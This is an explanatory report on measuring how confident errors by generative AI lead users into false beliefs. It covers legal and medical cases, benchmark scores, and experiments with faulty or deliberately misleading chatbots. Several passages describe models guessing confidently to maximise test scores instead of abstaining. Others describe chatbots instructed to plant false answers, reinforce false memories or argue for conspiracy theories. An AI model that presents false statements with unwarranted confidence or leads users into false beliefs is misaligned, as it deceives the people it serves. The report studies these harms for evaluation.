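# Evaluating how confident errors by generative AI give users false beliefs

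## What the harm is and what counts as evidence of it

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video in reply to a request. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. Plausible text is often true, but not always. A system makes a confident error when it presents a false statement as fact, with no sign of doubt. A hallucination is false or invented content that a model produces in reply to an ordinary request, whether hedged or not. A model can avoid giving a wrong answer by abstaining, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know". Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

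Some users believe the confident errors they read. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), by a team at Google DeepMind, includes this harm in its taxonomy of generative AI risks as "Propagating misconceptions/false beliefs". According to the paper's appendix, the category covers false, misleading or low-quality output that "causes people to develop false or inaccurate perceptions and beliefs". So an output that nobody believes falls outside the definition, however wrong it is.

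The category also covers much more than chatbots' mistakes. Its example is a synthetic video of a nuclear explosion that sets off a mass panic. The appendix marks this as a real event, but the article it cites is about a faked photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon, which in May 2023 led several news outlets to report an explosion and briefly moved the stock market. In both cases a fake circulates among strangers, whereas a chatbot's mistake reaches a user who asked it a question. A figure for "false beliefs" under this heading may therefore be largely about fakes, so it is worth checking what the figure covers before using it.

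### Why outputs alone cannot settle it

Weidinger and colleagues sort evaluations into three layers, using misinformation as their worked example. The capability layer covers a system's outputs in isolation from its users, such as how likely it is to produce factually incorrect statements. The human interaction layer covers effects on the people who use the system. Whether an incorrect statement misleads anyone depends on the reader, the setting, and product features such as labels on synthetic content. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society at large, such as effects on trust in shared media, which depend on factors such as whether there are institutions that check facts.

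A high error rate at the first layer does not imply much harm at the second. Almost no one would believe a video of a cat scuba diving, but many people may believe a less blatant falsehood, depending on what they already know and how much they trust the source. For the human interaction layer, Weidinger and colleagues suggest measuring deception and persuasion. Much of the deception research they cite tests whether people can tell AI-generated content from human-made content, which is of little use here because someone typing questions into a chatbot usually knows that a machine is answering. The persuasion tests are more relevant because they measure whether exposure to an output leads people to false beliefs.

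Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* that an evaluator can judge a factual error from a single response, but can establish an effect on a person only by measuring the person. Once experiments with people have tied a pattern in the output to an effect on users, they accept an automated test for that pattern in place of further experiments.

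Few evaluators had done that work by 2023. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, reported that 85.6% of the safety evaluations their team had collected addressed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the collection covered all kinds of risk and included only what the team and its reviewers knew of up to October 2023. Later reviews found a similar pattern. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team, found that most of more than 200 evaluations centred on the model. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), by a separate group, examined nearly 800 measures from the computing literature and found that they mainly assess models or their outputs.

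### The chain from error to action

To show that a confident error has given someone a false belief, an evaluator has to establish a chain of events, and each link needs its own evidence:

1. The system states an error. This takes a record of the actual output and a reliable source to check it against.
2. The user sees the error. A wrong sentence in a long answer that the user skims may have no effect at all.
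3. The user accepts it.
4. The user goes on believing it after the conversation ends, and perhaps after meeting a correction.
5. The user acts on it. A false belief can exist without this, but action raises the stakes, and outside an experiment it is often the only trace that the belief leaves.

The evidence must also show that the AI system caused the false belief, because many people hold false beliefs that no chatbot gave them. Experiments test this with a control group, whose members do the same task without the AI system and so show what people would have believed anyway.

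Acceptance can be measured in two ways that are easy to confuse. Wrong-answer acceptance is the share of wrong answers shown to users that they accept. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the person accepts 88, including 8 of the wrong ones. Wrong-answer acceptance is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and false trust is 8 out of 88, or about 9%. A more accurate chatbot would lower false trust even if its users were no better at spotting mistakes.

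Disinformation is one of two harms that can look like the harm from confident errors. It involves someone creating a falsehood with the explicit intent to deceive or cause harm, while a confident error requires no such intent. In disinformation, the system may be working exactly as its user wishes, and the people deceived may never have used it. Weidinger and colleagues classify disinformation campaigns separately, under malicious use.

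The other neighbouring harm is dependence on AI, which is easy to confuse with false belief because "overreliance" can refer to either. In the DeepMind taxonomy, the term means that people become emotionally or materially dependent on a model, for example by losing their critical thinking skills through heavy use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes overreliance in similar terms. The term has an older meaning in human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises that literature and describes over-reliance as a misuse of automation that can result in an "error of commission", in which a person follows incorrect advice. The older meaning, accepting a system's answer when it is wrong, is the useful one for studying false beliefs. People can do this the first time they use a system,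 before they depend on it, and those who depend on a chatbot every day can still catch its mistakes.

### Two cases

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He developed hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. The cause was bromism, or bromide poisoning. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months using sodium bromide he had bought online instead of salt. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre; the normal range is 0.9 to 7.3 mg.

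The laboratory evidence that the man had bromide poisoning is about as strong as it can be, but the case is weak evidence of a confident error by ChatGPT. The doctors had no record of the conversation and write that they will never know with certainty what ChatGPT told him. The man said he had read there that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". It is unclear whether that qualification comes from ChatGPT or from the doctors, but as a statement about cleaning, the claim may not be false. When the doctors put a similar question to an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. This makes the man's account more credible, but it doesn't show what he saw. It is also unclear what he believed. He used bromide for three months, which suggests that he thought it safe to eat,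 but he called the diet a personal experiment, and he seems to have wanted to cut out chloride before he used the chatbot.

The record is much better in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and Moffatt kept a screenshot. The airline's actual policy, which was on another page of the same website, did not allow applications after travel. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

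That establishes the error and the exposure. The tribunal had Moffatt's word as evidence of acceptance, and tested it against Moffatt's conduct. Moffatt booked one flight on the day of the conversation and another five days later, relying on the same reply, and applied for the refund the day after the second booking. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, found the reliance reasonable, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. So there is evidence for every link, including a belief that lasted at least five days, though the standard of proof was "more likely than not" and the belief was inferred from behaviour.

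In Moffatt's case, Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The chatbot may have been a generative system, or it may have returned text that an employee had written in advance. Writers on AI often cite the decision as evidence of harm from generative AI, but it shows only that a customer can lose money by believing a confident error from an automated assistant.

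### What incident counts can tell

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed a larger collection of cases, made up of 499 publicly reported incidents from two online repositories. For each incident they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups who suffered them, and every failure that contributed. They based their list of harms partly on the DeepMind taxonomy. Their list of failures includes hallucination, defined as a system making false or misleading claims as if they were facts, which is close to what this report calls a confident error. Hallucination appeared in 56 incidents, about 11%, and malicious use appeared in 198.

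Most of the incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the system. Among those who had, hallucination was the failure that most often led to harm. This is the best reason in the study to take confident errors seriously, but the 56 incidents are not a count of deceived users. The interacting group includes companies that build or deploy AI as well as ordinary users, and the only type of harm that tended to fall on this group was damage to reputation, which someone can suffer without holding a false belief.

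In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, the slides for a talk on the study, Li and Bickersteth also count 68 incidents of propagated misconceptions or false beliefs. The text of the paper gives numbers for the failures but not this one. The coding rules could make this count too high or too low. When a report did not reveal whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed the "worst-case scenario", which can add false beliefs that nobody confirmed. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been a mistake. They also recorded at most two harms per incident, which can leave out real false beliefs. The slides include the case of a Colorado lawyer who mistakenly cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer presumably believed that the cases existed, but the recorded harms are to reputation and to civil liberties,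 so the incident does not seem to be among the 68. And because the scheme codes harms separately from causes, a belief that someone planted with a deepfake can be counted together with one that came from a chatbot's mistake.

Even a perfect count would not give a rate, because the repositories have no record of a suitable denominator, such as the number of confident errors that users saw. The count itself is also badly skewed. Li and colleagues warn that sensational events may be over-reported, that people hide unsanctioned use of AI at work, and that harms which build up slowly rarely count as an "incident". People who still hold a false belief also don't know there is anything to report, so these incidents reach a database only when something exposes the error, such as a judge looking up a citation. The figure of 68 out of 499 therefore doesn't measure the share of AI harm that consists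 of false beliefs, and the small absolute number is no reason for reassurance.

### Why a confident error might stick

The case for worrying about the fourth link, lasting belief, comes mainly from psychology. A 2023 argument is roughly that people, including young children, form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when they learn from someone who seems confident and knowledgeable. Human speakers signal doubt with an "I think", a pause or a correction, whereas generative models produce fluent, assured answers whether they are right or wrong. People also tend to ask a chatbot when they are unsure and most open to persuasion. Once they have an answer, they become less curious and give later evidence less weight. Hearing the same falsehood again strengthens their belief in it, even if it contradicts what they knew before. On this view, a correction a week later comes too late.

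Each step has some research behind it, but most of that research is about people learning from other people or from repeated statements, and none of it measured what chatbot users believed a week later. The step about fluent assurance also describes the systems of 2023. Models can hedge or abstain, and how often current ones do has to be measured. People may also discount a chatbot's confidence once they have caught it in a few mistakes, and then the analogy with a knowledgeable teacher would fail. The argument is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that experiments could contradict. If it is right, users will accept an error more often when the wording is assured than when it is hedged, and a good part of the resulting belief will survive a correction.

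## Measuring how often a system gives confident wrong answers

Measuring the system's errors is the easiest part of the evaluation because it requires no users. An evaluator asks the system a set of questions, allows it to abstain, grades each reply as correct, wrong or abstained, and records how confident each reply sounded. The evaluator's choices at each step affect the result.

One example is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or discarded ambiguous ones. For example, where a question asked "which case" addressed a point of contract law, the program specified a Privy Council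 case from 2020. The models answer from memory, without web search, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

Another model then grades the replies. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" counts as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Some of the grading rules are poorly suited to studying false beliefs. If a model replies that it doesn't know and then names two people who might be the answer, the reply counts as not attempted, though a user could easily remember the wrong name. Answering "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" for a software version counts as incorrect but would hardly mislead anyone.

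The instructions also require the answer alone, which leaves little room for hedging, so most wrong answers in this test are confident errors. In ordinary chatbot replies, which are longer, an evaluator has to mark each wrong statement as hedged or unhedged before counting the confident errors.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

Researchers use "confidence" to mean at least three things. The first is hedging words, such as "probably" or "I think", which users normally see. The second is the percentage a model states when someone asks how sure it is. The third is the model's internal probability, which is the chance that it would produce a particular answer, calculated from the numbers it computes for each possible next piece of text.

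A model's internal probability, stated confidence and hedging words can indicate different levels of certainty. A model might produce an answer with an internal probability of 55%, state 90% when asked, and use no hedging words. The internal probability also depends on phrasing, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability of the same answer. Hedging words matter most for false beliefs because they reach the user, and measuring their effect requires experiments with people. The internal probability and stated confidence help an evaluator find out whether there was any uncertainty to express.

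Calibration is easiest to check when a model states its confidence as a percentage. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%. It gets 70 of the first hundred right and 60 of the second. The model is well calibrated at 60% but overconfident by 20 points at 90%, where it made 30 errors instead of the 10 expected from a calibrated model.

A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. If it is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong on 40% of questions and its confidence scores don't help users decide which answers to check. Jackson and colleagues use "calibration" more loosely, to mean a model's ability to abstain when it lacks the answer. Their test records whether a model answered, not the confidence it reported, so it can't measure calibration in the stricter sense.

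### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the blame for confident wrong answers to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average by answering, which is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday is right about one time in 365. Developers who train and choose models for high scores on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

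The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, set *t* = *k*/(1 + *k*) and solve for *k*:

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold of 50% therefore needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 points, and 90% needs 9. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, answering them all with a penalty of 1 earns about 60 − 40 = 20 points. With a penalty of 3, it earns about 60 − 120 = −60, so the model would do better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the test's instructions, so that the model has a rule for when to answer.

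Their explanation of why guessing survives training is mainly mathematical, and they don't measure how much different scoring would reduce guessing. They also argue that a model trained to imitate text will get some facts wrong in any case, especially facts that rarely appear in the text.

### What the AA-Omniscience scores mean

Jackson and colleagues report three figures for each model:

- Accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
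- Hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + abstained)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

The index has a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so a model that maximised it would answer whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong. That is a low bar for a question about a drug dose, for example. The instructions also omit the size of the penalty, so some of the difference between models may come from how cautiously they interpret the same sentence.

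The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions that the model got right. The share of all replies that are wrong is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions that the model did not get right. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so about 22% of its replies were wrong (0.26 × 84%). Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5.1 has a hallucination rate of about 70% on the current version, but the share of its replies that are wrong is also about 22%.

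Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the current version, v1.1, on 27 October 2026. The company removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models and questions it had already made public, and it revised ambiguous ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, v1.1 has 3,000 private questions, and each model is tested on them once.

| Model (v1.1, autumn 2026) | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all replies | Wrong, of answers given |
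|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 70% | 22% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 50% | 19% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 7% |

The last column leaves out abstentions and partially correct answers. Some of the other figures are also calculated. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46, and the difference is the 22% of replies that were wrong. It gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply the other numbers. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 61.6% correct and a hallucination rate of 49.8%, are less certain because they come from a November 2026 compilation of scores, but the compilation's figures for Fable 5.1 match those from Artificial Analysis. The GPT-6 Astra figures also imply an index of about 42, close to the 44 that Artificial Analysis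 listed for it on the older version.

Of the three models, Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but it also gives the most wrong answers because it seldom abstains. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it attempted 93.4% of the questions on the older version of the test. Compared with its predecessor, Fable 5, it gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred questions, which left the index unchanged. GPT-6 Astra gives fewer wrong answers overall than Fable 5.1, but it is wrong about as often when it answers.

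Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers per hundred questions than Fable 5.1, and about 17 fewer wrong ones. On these figures, it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A low hallucination rate isn't enough by itself, because a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. Its index of 0 would still have put it fourth of the 36 models in the 2025 results. The best index then was 4.8, so the best models have improved a great deal in a year.

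Newer models have since taken the lead in accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. But a ranking by accuracy can't show how often either model answers wrongly when it could have abstained.

### Questions people might really ask

These percentages don't measure how often models err in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they gave the models no search tools, whereas many chatbots can look things up. The mix of questions also affects the result. Models scored 2 points lower on average after the change to v1.1, a drop that Artificial Analysis attributes to the new question set. The test is good for comparing how readily models guess under the same conditions, but measuring errors in ordinary use requires questions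 closer to those that people ask.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tried this in an audit published in August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask about a claim they were checking. They put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing the fact check, and again afterwards. In the first five months they found 39 major errors. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model said a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window was real, and Grok said a fire in Saudi Arabia was in Tel Aviv.

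These errors are on topics that people were already arguing about, so a test of settled facts would miss them. But Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions or replies, so the 39 can't be turned into an error rate. One item on the list can cover up to four models, so 39 isn't an exact count of wrong replies either. The sample of questions is also skewed, because fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful and matter to the public.

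Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI said that the test did not reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience, and that giving the models links to posts instead of the images or videos themselves affected the results. These are good reasons not to apply the findings directly to the consumer apps. But Google's retest is only weak evidence that its app handles such claims well. Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company, when fact checks of these claims were probably already online. Full Fact had seen models correct their answers by citing its articles, and that help isn't available to someone who asks in the first hours after a rumour starts.

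In other audits, results depended heavily on the questions and the date. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found false claims in 35% of chatbots' replies about controversial news, up from 18% a year earlier. In a later test by NPR and NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different questions, so they don't show how much chatbots improved.

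An audit with a fixed set of questions can at least produce an error rate. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks, some of them on civic topics such as voter ID. Many of the answers were accurate, but some models gave outdated facts as current, or described the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Asking every day also exposes answers that change from day to day, which a single run would miss. CitizenQuery-UK, a test from the ODI, a British institute that works on data policy, has more than 22,000 questions and answers generated from the government's website. It scores models on factuality and on how often they abstain. Its questions are closer to daily life than those in AA-Omniscience, but a program wrote them, and real people leave out details and make mistakes. A test that asks only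 for isolated facts would also miss failures like one found by the consumer group Which?, in which ChatGPT confidently gave advice on a £25,000 allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the allowance was £20,000.

To estimate an everyday error rate, an evaluator would need to check each factual claim in a random sample of real conversations. Even that would not show how many people the errors mislead. Suppose one chatbot is wrong in 10 of every 100 replies, and its users, who have learned to be wary, accept 3 of the wrong ones. If a second chatbot is wrong in only 5, but its users have stopped checking and accept 4, it misleads people more often despite having half the error rate.

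## Testing whether users come to believe the wrong answers

To find out how often users accept errors, an evaluator has to put errors in front of people and record what they do. In the usual experiment, participants answer questions with help from an AI system whose accuracy the researchers know. As formulas, the two measures of acceptance are:

- Wrong-answer acceptance = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown
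- False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

They can move in opposite directions, as in these invented counts for two chatbots that each give 100 answers:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers shown | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 8 |
| Right answers shown | 60 | 90 |
| Right answers accepted | 50 | 82 |
| Wrong-answer acceptance | 20/40 = 50% | 8/10 = 80% |
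| False trust | 20/70 = 29% | 8/90 = 9% |

B's users are much worse at catching mistakes, but less of what they accept is wrong because B makes fewer mistakes. Researchers usually set the error rate in an experiment, so false trust measured there is a poor guide to false trust in ordinary use. Wrong-answer acceptance is a better guide, though it can also change if people learn how reliable a system is.

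### Design choices

A control group is necessary because some users already believe the wrong answer before the chatbot gives it. A group that uses an accurate chatbot also helps, because it separates the effect of the falsehoods from the effect of chatting. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article to read. One group did nothing further, and the others read an honest or misleading summary, or discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot caused more false recollections than the misleading summary.

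Researchers can also compare each participant's answers before and after the AI's advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, received the AI's advice, and then updated their answer. This design shows who gave up a right answer, but it makes people commit to an answer first, which chatbot users often don't do.

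The errors can be planted by researchers or made naturally by a model. With planted errors, researchers know exactly what is false and can assign it at random, but an invented error may be easier or harder to spot than a real one. Natural errors are realistic but hard to produce on demand, and different users may see different ones. A good compromise is to record a model's own mistakes and show the same ones to every user.

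If every answer is wrong, each participant supplies a lot of data on errors. But any answer they trust is then a wrong one, so false trust is 100% by construction, and the experiment can't show whether people accept right answers more readily than wrong ones. A mix of right and wrong answers can show this, but a realistic mix takes many more questions, since a system that errs 5% of the time makes only one mistake in 20 answers on average. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) warns that early answers may create strong first impressions of the AI, so researchers should randomise the order of the answers.

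Participants should be free to say "I don't know". Otherwise an unsure person has to guess, and a wrong guess looks like a false belief. Confidence ratings also help separate guesses from beliefs if researchers collect one for each answer. A single rating at the end mixes confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones.

Finally, a retest after a delay can show whether a belief outlasts the session, which is a separate step between the AI's error and the user acting on it. Retests are expensive, and some participants don't come back.

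### Puzzles with a secretly faulty chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, combined planted errors, a mix of right and wrong answers, and comparisons without AI. They ran three preregistered experiments (with hypotheses recorded in advance) on a total of 1,372 participants. Each participant tried seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

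Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, participants without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty.

Access to the chatbot also raised confidence. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it. That rating covered all seven puzzles, so it doesn't show how sure people were of their wrong answers. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle. Average confidence was 82 with the chatbot available and 78 without it. Confidence did not differ significantly between accurate and faulty answers.

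Reports of the study give either 80% or 73% as the share of faulty answers that people followed. Both figures are in the paper and cover only the puzzles on which participants opened the chat. The 80% comes from the first experiment. The 73% pools all three experiments, including conditions in which participants had a time limit, or received payment and immediate feedback. In the pooled data, people rejected the faulty answer and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time.

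The 80% measures how often participants accepted wrong answers, but it overstates how many errors the chatbot caused. The planted answers were ones people tend to reach by themselves, and the control group got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points. Participants opened the chat on only 53% of the faulty trials, so if the chatbot had no effect when they left it closed, it raised the rate of wrong answers by about 27 points when they opened it (14.3 ÷ 0.53). That is still a large effect, but only about a third of what the 80% might suggest.

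These figures also give a break-even point. An accurate answer raised accuracy by 25.2 points and a faulty one lowered it by 14.3. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, access changes average accuracy by

25.2*p* − 14.3(1 − *p*) points.

This is above zero when *p* is more than 14.3/39.5, or about 36%. (The rounded effects in the paper's abstract, +25 and −15, give 37.5%.) People who copied every answer would break even at 46%, their accuracy without help. The participants' break-even point was lower because they rejected faulty answers more often than accurate ones.

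If the effects held constant, a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would raise average accuracy by about 21 points. In every 1,000 puzzles, its 100 wrong answers would still cause people to make about 14 additional errors. So a system can make its users better informed on average and still give some of them false beliefs.

The effects probably wouldn't stay the same, because people may consult a reliable chatbot more often and question it less. The puzzles also differ from factual questions because a puzzle contains everything needed to check the answer, whereas someone who asks about a drug or a tax rule usually has to look elsewhere.

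### Film questions that the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Participants answered six factual questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could abstain. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. In the first experiment, participants could query a model called Step 3.5 Flash. In the other four, the researchers replayed replies the model had given earlier, three for each question.

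The model was wrong in 16 of its 18 recorded replies, according to the paper's answer key. The two acceptable replies were that the turtle is green and that a football team's shirts are white.

Study 2, the only one of the five studies that measured confidence, had 812 participants. Half of them earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by abstaining.

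| Study 2 | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 17.3% | 1.4% | 21.1% | 1.8% |
| Correct | 27.6% | 10.0% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| Wrong (calculated) | 55.1% | 88.6% | 45.5% | 80.9% |
| Confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

The paper doesn't report the share of wrong answers, but it can be calculated from the other figures if they are shares of all six questions, as the paper's description suggests. Without payment, AI access raised the share of wrong answers by 33.5 percentage points. About half of these wrong answers replaced an "I don't know" (15.9 points), and the rest replaced correct answers (17.6 points). If "correct" instead meant the share of attempted questions, the increase would be about 29 points, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the denominator.

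Payment reduced the effect of the AI but didn't remove it. Among people with access, payment raised correct answers from 10% to 17% and cut the average number of questions on which they requested advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six. It also reduced wrong answers among people without access, so the gap between the groups stayed at about 35 points. In Study 3, the researchers reminded paid participants of the stakes before every question. Payment raised "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% among people with AI access, still far below the 41% among paid participants without it.

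Asking participants to rate their confidence may also change how they answer. Study 3 left out the confidence ratings, and unpaid participants without AI then said "I don't know" to 32% of the questions, up from 17%. The calculated increase in wrong answers from AI access was 47 points, compared with 33.5 in Study 2. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for confidence ratings had encouraged people to guess. An evaluator who needs both the ratings and an estimate of this increase could ask only half of the participants for ratings.

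The study deliberately used questions that the model would get wrong, so these increases are not estimates for everyday use. The researchers acknowledge that people might abstain more or less when the advice is usually right.

### From a quiz answer to a belief

Someone who enters a wrong answer in a quiz may believe it, be guessing, or be copying the advice on the screen because nothing depends on the answer. The film experiments show some signs of copying. Unpaid participants in Study 2 asked for advice on nearly every question and got 10% right. Someone who copied every reply would have scored about 11%, if the graders accepted the two replies that match the answer key.

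The confidence ratings suggest that many participants also believed what they copied. An average of 76 out of 100 is hard to explain if most thought they were guessing. Payment provides another check, because with equal rewards and penalties, answering earns money on average only for someone who is more than 50% likely to be right. People who were about 74% confident therefore had good reason to answer. But ten cents is a weak incentive, and paid participants without AI still answered 79% of the questions even though their average confidence was only 38.

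Another approach is to test whether people use the false information. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) gives participants a quiz and also asks them to summarise a science article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. Putting a wrong detail in a travel plan is closer to acting on it than giving a wrong quiz answer is, though a participant could still paste the detail in without thinking.

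Researchers can also ask users directly what they believe. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how likely the theory was to be true, which is better evidence of belief than a quiz answer. In the first of four experiments, a model instructed to argue for the theory raised average belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. But this experiment measured the effect of deliberate persuasion, which may differ from the effect of an ordinary chatbot error such as a wrong date.

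### What happens later

None of these results shows how long the beliefs last. Shaw and Nave tested people in a single session, and *Slip Through the Chat* tested only immediate recall, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*.

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) included a retest in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some then answered a chatbot's questions, five of which contained a false detail. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. The control group went straight to the memory test.

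| False memories, of five possible | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |
| Control group | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Difference | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

Chan and colleagues report that false memories from the chatbot remained constant. The chatbot group's total did, but the control group made more mistakes after a week, so the difference due to the chatbot shrank by about a third. A retest without a control group would not have shown this. The remaining difference of 16 points is good evidence that a chatbot can leave lasting false memories, but this chatbot praised people for wrong answers to leading questions, which is very different from an ordinary hallucination.

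Studies of persuasion also find that part of the effect lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. That experiment measured agreement with political opinions, which may fade faster or slower than a belief about a fact.

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) is a useful model for designing a longer retest, although its chatbot corrected misconceptions instead of creating them. The researchers repeated the survey after 10 days and two months. By the second retest, 8% to 20% of participants had dropped out, depending on the group, so the researchers compared the initial beliefs of those who stayed and those who left. They found no significant difference.

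Researchers who create false beliefs also have a duty to correct them, which makes it harder to measure how long those beliefs last. Costello and colleagues corrected them immediately, with a second conversation that rebutted the false claims. In their first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This suggests that such beliefs can be corrected, at least when the correction is prompt and specific. But after that correction, a retest a week later could not have shown how long an uncorrected error lasts. To measure that, researchers have to delay the correction, which is easier to justify when the error is about the colour of a cartoon turtle than when it is about medical advice.

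### Monitoring real conversations

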